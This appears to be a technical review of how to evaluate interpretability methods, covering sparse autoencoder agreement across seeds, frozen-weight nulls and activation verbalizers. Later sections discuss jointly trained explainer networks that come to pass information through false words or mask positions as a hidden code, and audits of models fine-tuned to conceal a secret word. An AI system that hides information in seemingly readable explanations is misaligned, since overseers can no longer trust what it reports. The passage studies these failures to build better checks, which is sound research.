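Suppose two autoencoders represent the same plane in activation space, one with directions at 0° and 90° and the other with directions at 45° and 135°. Each latent's closest match in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.71. A threshold of 0.7 therefore counts every latent as matched, while a threshold of 0.8 counts none. Many studies of agreement between dictionaries use 0.7, but that convention has no special justification in a case like this one.

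Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several kinds of autoencoder. For every kind, raising the threshold lowered the share of latents that reappeared reliably, but it did not change which kinds were most consistent. Rankings may therefore be fairly safe, but a claim such as "half of the latents are reproducible" always depends on the threshold.

The definition of a match also varies. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean best cosine, the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and a stricter share based on separate one-to-one assignments of the encoder and decoder vectors. A latent counts toward the stricter share only if both assignments give it the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7. The paper takes the absolute value of each cosine, so opposite directions also count as a match. That is questionable for decoder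 vectors, because latent activations are never negative, so two opposite vectors push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses increasingly strict definitions, and argues that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee that the same features will reappear. Its sparse-probing scores differed by less than 0.04 between autoencoders trained on the full data and those trained on random subsets.

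Similar vectors may not be enough for editing a model through its latents. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have similar effects on the model's final output, as well as how many have high cosine similarity. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Agreement between seeds

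The similarity between two autoencoders trained on the same model sets a ceiling for every other comparison. Paulo and Belrose measured it by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. For autoencoders with about 32,000 latents trained on one layer of Pythia-160m, 42 per cent of the latents were shared under the strict definition, which requires the encoder and decoder assignments to agree. The 30 per cent figure reported earlier came from autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

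Training more autoencoders finds counterparts for only some of the unmatched latents. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents can still get good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words.

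Agreement also depends on how the tester builds the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell as they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues measured agreement more precisely with 96 autoencoders for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They calculated how often each latent reappeared in the other 95 dictionaries, using nearest neighbours and a threshold of 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of those dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The average latent reappeared in about three-quarters of them.

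| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

To keep most latents inactive, the ReLU version penalizes activity, JumpReLU learns a minimum activation for each latent, and TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. The most stable design rebuilt the activations least accurately, so stability alone does not measure quality. Because stability differs between designs, a ceiling measured with one cannot be used for another. More training would not have removed the difference between seeds, since the unstable share for TopK levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

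Unstable latents contributed less to the reconstruction than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for their being active less often, and the reconstruction still degraded much less. Language-model descriptions mentioned a substring in 38.9 per cent of cases for unstable latents, against 11.3 per cent for stable ones. Counting every latent equally exaggerates the practical difference between two dictionaries, so a tester could weight matches by how much each latent contributes to the reconstruction.

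Some unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same structure, as in the example of the rotated plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one seed's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other seeds. However, overlap between subspaces needs its own chance level, because a random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions contains, on average, 60 per cent of the squared length of any vector.

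Stability also avoids the problem of different coordinates, because the tester never compares a vector from one model with a vector from the other. The tester matches latents across seeds within the trained model, does the same within the null model, and compares the shares of stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with a trained and a randomly initialized GPT-2. Over a wide range of thresholds, the trained model kept a large set of stable latents, while the random model lost most of its stable latents, even though descriptions of its latents could still get high scores.

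It is a little surprising that latents tied to single tokens did not keep the random model's dictionaries stable across seeds. One possible reason is that the dictionary had only 16,384 latents for GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so each seed may have covered a different subset of tokens. If so, a larger dictionary might reduce the gap between the trained and random models without any change to either model.

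### Dictionaries that start from the same weights

Any of these comparisons works only if the autoencoders start from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, had started them all from the same seed. Other researchers had reported good matches between Gemma Scope autoencoders for neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed contributed to those matches.

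The effect could be large. Suppose two decoder vectors start in the same place, and each still has a cosine of 0.9 with its starting point after training. If they moved in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which counts as a match at a threshold of 0.7. If each has a cosine of 0.8 with the starting point, their cosine with each other is 0.64, which is below the threshold. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that most decoder vectors in one autoencoder were still near their starting values after 5 per cent of training, when most of the improvement in reconstruction had already happened. A tester who used one seed for the trained and null models might find similar dictionaries because neither had moved far, and wrongly conclude that the explainer ignores the model.

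### Synthetic features that most designs missed

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, released in February 2026 and later revised, uses matching to test whether autoencoders find the right features. This requires synthetic data, for which the researchers choose the features. They drew 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions and built each activation as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents, of which about 20 could be active at a time, and counted a feature as recovered if its nearest latent had a cosine above 0.8. The chance level for that cosine is about 0.40, so very few of the recoveries can be luck.

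In the more realistic version of the experiment, some features were active thousands of times as often as others. Three of the four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the 3,200 features. Of these three, BatchTopK recovered the most features (297), and JumpReLU recovered 225. The fourth design, TopK, did considerably better. In the other version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU still explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three features.

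These results show clearly that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without having found the features. They are weaker evidence of how autoencoders perform on real activations. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, and in the distribution used, the most frequent 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature activity. Counting recovered features therefore makes the dictionaries look worse than weighting them by activity would.

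The version with equally common features may also be too hard for an encoder that makes a single pass over the activation. Suppose the encoder had every true feature as one of its vectors, and each active feature had a weight of 1. An inactive feature has a random cosine with each of the 20 active ones, so its total response has a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would respond more strongly than 1, the typical response of an active feature. The encoder would therefore have difficulty picking out the right 20 even with a perfect dictionary.

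The researchers repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the mean best cosine was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. All four explained at least 77 per cent of the variance. TopK scored so much higher than the others that it is hard to generalize from these experiments to sparse autoencoders as a whole.

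### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

With real activations nobody knows the true features, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with ones that could learn only in part. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2,304 entries in its activation vectors, and gave each autoencoder 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training text. There were three restricted designs:

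- The frozen decoder has random decoder vectors that never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random vectors, and each one can move only as long as its cosine with its starting value stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns as usual.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder vectors, which fix what each latent responds to. The autoencoder learns only how strong a response must be to count, and the decoder.

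According to the paper's summary, these designs match fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability figures are auto-interpretability scores, measured as accuracy, and the probing figures are for a single latent. Causal editing swaps latents to change one fact about a city in the model's output, such as its country, without changing the others.

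The detailed results for the BatchTopK design, averaged over three seeds, are less uniform:

| Design | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

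No single restricted design matched the trained autoencoder on every score. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly on causal editing, and the 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse on probing. Choosing the best of several nulls for each score makes the nulls look stronger than any one of them is.

The scores also have different baselines. Guessing gives 0.5 on the probing task, so the frozen encoder achieved about 62 per cent of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing, although its raw score was 88 per cent as high. It may have done well partly because the tester picks the best of 73,728 latents. Among that many, some random latents will correlate with almost any property, just as some random vector will lie fairly close to any given direction.

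For causal editing, the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it also scores about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder autoencoder explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the fully trained version scored 0.527. Both scores are close to 0.5, so neither dictionary was much use for editing. The result for Gemma's layer 12 is more informative because the trained and soft-frozen versions both scored well above 0.5.

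Statistical tests favour the trained autoencoders more than the summary implies. Across the layers and models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better than the restricted designs in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each design had three seeds, so the comparisons that were not significant had little power to detect a real difference.

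### How much a frozen autoencoder can still learn

A frozen design works as a null only to the extent that it prevents learning, and the soft-frozen decoder allows a good deal of learning. Each vector can turn up to 37° from its starting direction (a cosine of 0.8), so a vector that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, six times the chance level of 0.10. Such partial alignment may be enough for good scores. The researchers conclude that the decoder cannot align with meaningful features, because they calculate that the probability of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 vectors is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but their calculation covers only vectors that point exactly at the feature.

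A tighter restriction gives a better test. Raising the required cosine to 0.95 limits alignment to about 0.31 from the same starting position. This lowered the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, which are still surprisingly high for such a small range of movement. These results support the paper's argument more strongly than those from the original setting, though the encoder was still free to learn.

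The encoder matters most for interpretability because it determines which texts activate a latent. Both designs with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder, so their high description scores are not evidence that random latents are interpretable. With the encoder frozen instead, only about 30 per cent of the latents scored above 0.7, while fully trained latents averaged 0.90.

*SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses latents to explain predictions about clinical trials, found a clear difference between a trained dictionary and an entirely random one. It tested each latent on passages written to fit a different latent's name. Random directions and individual neurons were active on 36 to 66 per cent of these mismatched passages, and trained latents on 2 to 4 per cent. The mismatched passages are essential because a latent that is active on nearly everything will also respond to passages that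 fit its name. However, this random dictionary had no trained parts, so it is an easier null to beat than the frozen designs.

### A null for the explainer

The usual randomization test randomizes the studied model, but these experiments keep that model's learned weights and randomize part of the explainer. If the partly randomized autoencoder scores almost as well as the fully trained one, the autoencoder's own training adds little to the score. The score may still depend on what the studied model learned, because both autoencoders read the same trained activations. For example, if the model has learned to represent sentiment, a random projection of its activations can contain a lot of information about sentiment.

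The two kinds of null test different things, and a tester can combine them in four runs: a trained and a restricted autoencoder on the trained model, and the same pair on a random model. If restricting the autoencoder barely changes the score but randomizing the model lowers it sharply, the score mainly reflects information in the activations. If neither change affects the score, it is a poor measure of what either the autoencoder or the model learned. The researchers report that each autoencoder took about 12 hours on one GPU, so the four runs would be practical for a model of Gemma's size.

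The paper's conclusion became narrower in revision. The first abstract said that autoencoders recover only 9 per cent of true features and fail "at their core task", and that they "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gives a figure of 7 to 9 per cent and limits it to three of the four designs. It concludes that current metrics cannot certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, and offers the frozen designs as a protocol for future evaluations. The revised claim fits the evidence much better, because a weak metric can give a good dictionary and a bad one similar scores, so a near-tie cannot show that the trained dictionary is bad.

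TopK recovered features best on synthetic data, but its frozen versions were still competitive on Gemma. The researchers take this as a sign that TopK's advantage on synthetic data does not carry over to real models. It is equally possible that TopK finds better features in Gemma but the scores do not reflect this.

An independent audit supports caution about score differences in either direction. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test in the SAEBench collection five times on one autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For single runs, a difference in one-latent probing had to exceed about 0.035 to be reliable, more than the 0.03 between the frozen decoder and the trained autoencoder. The thresholds were 0.016 for interpretability and 0.004 for the overall causal-editing score. These figures cover only the noise from repeating the evaluation.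 Retraining the autoencoder adds more, and the causal-editing scores of the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoders had a standard deviation of 0.049 across seeds.

Chanin also found that targeted probe perturbation scores got worse as autoencoders trained longer. This is another reason to give little weight to the SAEBench result in which an untrained Pythia model beat the trained one on this test. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable test in the audit, and would be a good choice for repeating the frozen comparisons.

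### Matching frozen dictionaries across seeds

Feature matching could separate the frozen designs from trained autoencoders even where the scores do not. On Gemma, two frozen decoders with different seeds would have a mean best cosine of about 0.10, the level for random vectors. If two soft-frozen vectors started from unrelated points and turned as far as allowed towards the same feature, each would have a cosine of 0.6 with that feature and they would have a cosine of about 0.36 with each other. Neither design would produce many matches at a threshold of 0.7. In contrast, Gerasimov and colleagues found that over half of the latents in each autoencoder design they tested on GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run, at least at moderate sparsity.

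Frozen decoders are bound to agree poorly across seeds because their vectors are random and stay fixed during training, so matching latents by their activations would be more informative. The encoders are still trained, and latents from different seeds may respond to the same texts even though their decoder vectors are unrelated. If so, the autoencoder has found reproducible structure that comparing decoder directions cannot detect. Otherwise, the high description scores belong to latents that depend largely on the random starting weights.

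## Null models and scores for explainers that can answer from the input alone

A verbalizer has knowledge of its own, so if it can tell from an activation what text the studied model is reading, it can describe that text without learning anything else about the studied model. Randomizing the weights will not reliably reveal this.

Suppose the studied model has wrongly learned to complete "Marie Curie was born in" with "Paris." The verbalizer recovers the sentence from the activation but describes the model as about to output "Warsaw," because it learned Curie's birthplace in its own training. The tester then randomizes the studied model. The verbalizer can no longer recover the sentence from the unfamiliar activations, so its description becomes nonsense. Both an output comparison and a score comparison may count this change as a pass, even though the original description was wrong about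 the model's answer, the only part that depended on what the model had learned.

The description is D = g(x̂(h)), where x̂(h) is the text that the explainer recovers from the activation h, and g(x) is what it would write about a text x. Any null model that garbles x̂ changes D. A better null keeps the text intact and removes everything else in the activation. The simplest way is to give the explainer the text and no activations.

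### A baseline with the text and no activations

Li and colleagues ran this comparison in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if a researcher can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of one token into a prompt for a language model, with no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about the activations of all the tokens at one layer.

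The questions came from six categories, such as the currency of a country or the constellation of a star. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in an output of up to 20 tokens. For the baseline, the researchers gave the original text and the question to the same language model as an ordinary prompt. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Ministral (8B) |
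|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though the researchers inserted the activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a success if any output contained the answer.

Some categories differed from the averages. With Llama, LIT was significantly better than the baseline at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and significantly worse at naming the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). The activations may have helped with the sports, but LIT had also been fine-tuned to answer questions and the baseline had not. A baseline with the same fine-tuning, on texts in place of activations, would be a closer match.

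Li and colleagues also checked whether a verbalizer could answer from text recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from the activations, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama's accuracy again averaged 0.64. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to answer the questions this way, though this does not prove that LIT recovers the text. Their finding that descriptions often reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge came from a further experiment, in which the verbalizer had knowledge that the studied model lacked.

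The tie with the baseline is a stronger objection to the questions than to the verbalizers. Any competent model that reads "United States" will represent the dollar in much the same way, so even a perfect verbalizer could do little better than a reader of the text. A more useful question has different right answers for different models reading the same text. Suppose a tester has k such models, uses each equally often, and accepts one answer per description. An explainer that sees only the text gives model j's answer with some probability pⱼ, whichever model the tester is asking about. Its expected accuracy is

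(1/k) Σⱼ pⱼ ≤ 1/k,

because the probabilities add up to at most 1. With three models, an accuracy clearly above one third must come from the activations.

### What a high reconstruction score leaves open

Natural language autoencoders come with a score that needs no questions at all. It is the fraction of variance explained when the reconstructor, the second of the two models, turns the description of an activation h back into a vector ĥ:

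FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or to have any connection in meaning with the activation. The initial fine-tuning on summaries of the input text helps to keep it readable, as does a penalty that limits how far later training can change the verbalizer.

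Because of the summaries, the verbalizer starts by describing texts. After this first stage it already explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, about half of its final score. The later gains could come from information about the model's own processing or from a fuller description of the text, and the score cannot distinguish the two.

One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies has the same ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The explanation at the end of that line already mentions a rabbit, and the model then uses "rabbit" as its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

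This is good evidence that the reconstructed direction affects what the model writes, but weaker evidence that the verbalizer read a plan in the activation, because a language model shown only the first line might well guess "rabbit" too. The experiment lacks a control that uses a description written from that line alone, edited and rebuilt in the same way.

A more direct comparison comes from Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, which uses a public natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The score there is

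r = (cos(ĥ, h) − c₀) / (1 − c₀),

where c₀ is the average cosine between a reconstruction and the activation of an unrelated passage. The verbalizer's explanations scored 0.84. The input text itself, passed to the same reconstructor, scored 0.27.

Dingeto concludes that the explanations do much more than restate the input, and attributes only part of the gap to the reconstructor's training on explanations. It is hard to judge how large that part is from this experiment, because the reconstructor was not trained to work from raw text. A stricter null would use explanations that a language model writes from the text alone, in the same style and at the same length, with a new reconstructor trained on them. If those explanations scored 0.80, the activations would add very little.

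### Words that are grounded and false

A score for a whole explanation also leaves open which of its claims matter. Dingeto therefore uses two measures for each claim. A claim is grounded if changing it, and nothing else, lowers the reconstruction score by more than a threshold τ:

r(z) − r(z′) > τ,

where z is the original explanation and z′ is the edited one. A claim is true if it is correct about the text that the studied model read. Grounding depends on the reconstructor and truth on the text, so a claim can have either property without the other.

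On the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims, and only 4.2 per cent were grounded at τ = 0.02. Paraphrasing a whole explanation preserved 89 per cent of its score, while masking its content words preserved 4 per cent. The reconstructor seems to use the general subject and ignore most details, so a false detail barely lowers the verbalizer's score. The 4.2 per cent is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected only 28 per cent of the topics that the activation was known to contain.

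A smaller model showed the opposite fault. Dingeto further trained two versions of Pythia-160M, one with an extra objective that kept 64 chosen words easy for a probe to read from the activations, and a control without it. Dingeto then trained a new verbalizer and reconstructor to describe each version. A word stated in a description counted as true if it occurred in the last 64 tokens of the text.

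| Measure | Control | Trained to keep words readable |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded at τ = 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Grounded at τ = 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| True | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Mean reconstruction score | 0.19 | 0.24 |

For the control, 48 per cent of the stated words were grounded and 6 per cent were true, so at least 42 per cent were grounded but false. A tester who measured only grounding would conclude that nearly half of the words described the activation.

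The size of this result depends on the threshold, since at τ = 0.10 the minimum falls to about 9 per cent. The control's reconstruction score is also poor, at 0.19. By contrast, false words scored highly in Dingeto's experiments with synthetic stories, where the researcher knows every fact. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94, and changing either false word lowered the score.

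The verbalizer and reconstructor had trained together and had apparently come to use false words as a code. To detect such codes, Dingeto scored the explanations with a second reconstructor that had never been trained on this verbalizer's output. The grounded share of the coded words fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, whereas a reconstructor that was merely weaker would have lowered their share too.

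These measurements need edits that change only the claim. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold.

### Selector networks that encode the answer

Selector networks can develop codes of the same kind. Suppose a selector may reveal one pixel of a photograph, and a second network, the predictor, has to guess from that pixel whether a classifier answered "cat" or "dog". If the two train together, the selector can learn to reveal a pixel in the top left corner for "cat" and one in the bottom right for "dog". The predictor is then always right, although the colour of the pixel is uninformative. If S is the position of the pixel, x_S its colour and y the classifier's answer,

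P(y = cat | x_S) = 0.5, but P(y = cat | x_S, S) is 0 or 1.

Such a selector passes an output comparison. If the tester randomizes the classifier and retrains the selector, the corners encode the random classifier's predictions, so the mask moves to the opposite corner wherever those predictions differ from the old ones. The selector does depend on the classifier's weights, but only through the final prediction, which the user could have read from the classifier directly.

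Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) described this failure in *Have We Learned to Explain?* and showed that popular methods that train the selector and predictor together are vulnerable to it. They proposed scoring the selections with a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the input. The positions of the pixels in a random subset don't depend on the class, so this predictor never learns the code, and its accuracy in the example would be 50 per cent. Dingeto's second reconstructor applies the same idea to text.

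Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) found that this remedy is incomplete. In *Explanations that Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, they define encoding as a case where the choice of features helps predict the label even when the values of those features are known. They prove that several existing scores, including the one from 2021, can fail to rank explanations without encoding above those with it.

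Stalder and colleagues trained the selector against a frozen classifier, which cannot adapt to develop a code with the selector. The selector could still exploit the outline of its mask. For example, the classifier may answer "dog" if the selector hides everything except a dog-shaped patch of carpet. A tester can check for this by filling the visible region with pixels from another photograph. If the classifier still answers "dog", it is responding to the shape of the mask.

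### Altered models that read the same text

Because an explainer that sees only the text is limited to 1/k, explainers can be tested on several altered copies of one model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* includes such a test, with 12 copies fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it, three for each of four base models. The words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". The researchers applied each base model's verbalizer, unchanged, to that model's three copies, using prompts that contained none of the words.

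Where the text was the same for all three copies, explanations named a copy's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. A verbalizer that only recovered the text would have named each word equally often for all three. This is strong evidence that these verbalizers use information beyond the input. The result may not extend to subtler information, since fine-tuning on a single word probably makes that word unusually prominent.

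Another result in the same paper is much easier to get from the text, though it looks equally strong. Some prompts contained an injected instruction, which tries to replace the user's task with a different one. A language model judged explanations to be about the injection 13 to 66 times as often for positions inside the injected text as for positions outside it. The injected text is visible in the prompt, so a description written without activations would show a similar pattern. On a dataset where the prompt tells the model to guard an access code, the judge accepted 68 to 86 per cent of explanations, partly because an explanation could pass by describing that ordinary instruction.

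A tester can also subtract the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned copy on the same text and have the verbalizer describe the difference. The subtraction should cancel much of what both models represent about the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* did this with 20 copies of each base model, and the descriptions included the secret word for most of the copies. The word often appeared even in descriptions of positions before the user's prompt.

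The same paper tested three copies of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on harmful advice, such as risky investments. An agent used the descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had changed, and its answers averaged 2.7 on a grader's scale of 1 to 5. A second agent, which had no access to the activations but could ask the original and fine-tuned models up to five questions, averaged 1.8. The second agent is a useful null for an audit because it estimates what a tester could learn from the models' outputs. Five questions is not many, though, and allowing more might narrow the gap.

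### False positives in word matching

Counting secret words is simple and needs no judge, but some words appear in descriptions of almost anything. The study that verbalized activation differences measured how often each word appeared for models that were concealing a different one. It sampled four descriptions of each vector and counted a hit if any of them contained the word. For Qwen2.5-7B, the hit rate for "book" was 40 per cent among models that had not been trained on it. If the samples were independent, a rate of about 12 per cent per description would produce this, because 1 − 0.88⁴ is 0.40.

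The false-positive rate determines how much a match is worth. Suppose an auditor knows that a model is concealing one of 20 equally likely words. With invented detection rates, let "book" appear 90 per cent of the time when it is the secret and 40 per cent of the time when it is not. Finding it raises the probability that it is the secret from 5 per cent to only

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11.

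If "snow" appears 30 per cent of the time when it is the secret and 1 per cent of the time otherwise, finding it raises the probability that it is the secret to about 0.61. "Snow" is therefore better evidence than the other word, despite its much lower detection rate.

The tester can measure these false-positive rates only on descriptions of other models, and has to measure them again whenever the verbalizer changes. When the researchers trained the Qwen verbalizer with a reward for naming the secret word, the average detection rate on new models rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent. Wrong words mostly stayed below 2 per cent, but "snow" now appeared in up to 12.6 per cent of the descriptions of some models with a different secret word.

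With a smaller reward, the verbalizer began to use words such as "secret" and "hint" at almost every position. These matches counted as successes because every model in that evaluation was concealing a word, but the verbalizer was apparently describing a guessing game regardless of its input. Testing it on models with no secret would have revealed this.

The comparison cases must also be unrelated to the case under test. Dingeto checked a probe by pairing each activation with the facts from the next row of the dataset. The probe should have scored zero after correction for chance, but it scored 0.163 because neighbouring rows often came from the same document. Pairing rows half the dataset apart reduced the score to chance.

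### Measures for written explanations

Word matching works only if the tester knows which word to expect, and it misses paraphrases. Other measures compare whole texts or check the claims in them.

| Measure | Works well for | Main weakness | Reference it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words | A known secret or fact | Misses paraphrases and counts chance mentions | The same word in descriptions of other models |
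| Embedding similarity | Comparing many pairs of explanations | A common style makes unrelated texts look similar | Unrelated activations and repeated samples |
| Similarity to a reference description, judged by a language model | Latents that already have descriptions | Penalizes a description that improves on the reference | Descriptions copied from similar latents |
| Checking each claim | Deciding which statements to believe | Rewards accurate summaries of the input | The same check on a text-only explainer |

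An embedding model turns each text into a vector, so that a tester can compare two explanations by cosine similarity. This handles paraphrases, but verbalizers tend to write to a pattern. In the study of activation differences, nearly all descriptions opened with a label for the genre and format of the text, which would make even unrelated ones look alike. The tester can correct for this by rescaling the similarity s:

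s′ = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀),

where s₀ is the average similarity between explanations of unrelated activations, and s₁ is the average between two samples for the same activation. Suppose the trained and null models' explanations have a similarity of 0.80, which seems high. If s₀ is 0.75 and s₁ is 0.90, s′ is only 0.33. Embeddings may also barely register a change of one name or a "not", so they are a poor way to compare explanations that differ in a single important fact.

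Two measures can also disagree about the same description. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned several language models to describe the latents of Llama 3.1 8B. One measure was a judge's rating of how closely each description matched an existing one. The other was a simulator score, the correlation between real activations and those predicted from the description. Both are on a scale where 100 is the maximum:

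| Source of the description | Match with the existing description | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Description of the most similar latent in the training data | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| The existing description | 100 | 43.3 |

The copy of Llama scored almost 24 points lower because its descriptions differed from the existing ones, yet they predicted the activations at least as well. Similarity to a reference is therefore a doubtful measure when an automatic procedure produced the reference. The third row is a useful null for a trained describer because it shows how well a describer can do by copying from similar examples.

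The researchers interpret the Llama copy's advantage as privileged access to its own internals, but some of it may come from the copy using the same coordinates as the activations it describes. A larger Llama model's simulator score for describing full activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 after the researchers trained a mapping from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's. The copy of the smaller model scored 49.7 without a mapping.

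Checking claims gives the most detail, but the usual check compares each claim with the input text, so a text-only explainer should do very well on it. The tester should therefore separate claims that can be checked against the text, such as "The passage is about Marie Curie", from claims about the model, such as what it believes or is about to do. The tester can check "The model is about to name Warsaw", for example, by letting the studied model finish the sentence. The most informative claims to check are those on which the verbalizer and the text-only explainer disagree, because there the model's behaviour can show whether access to the activations helped.
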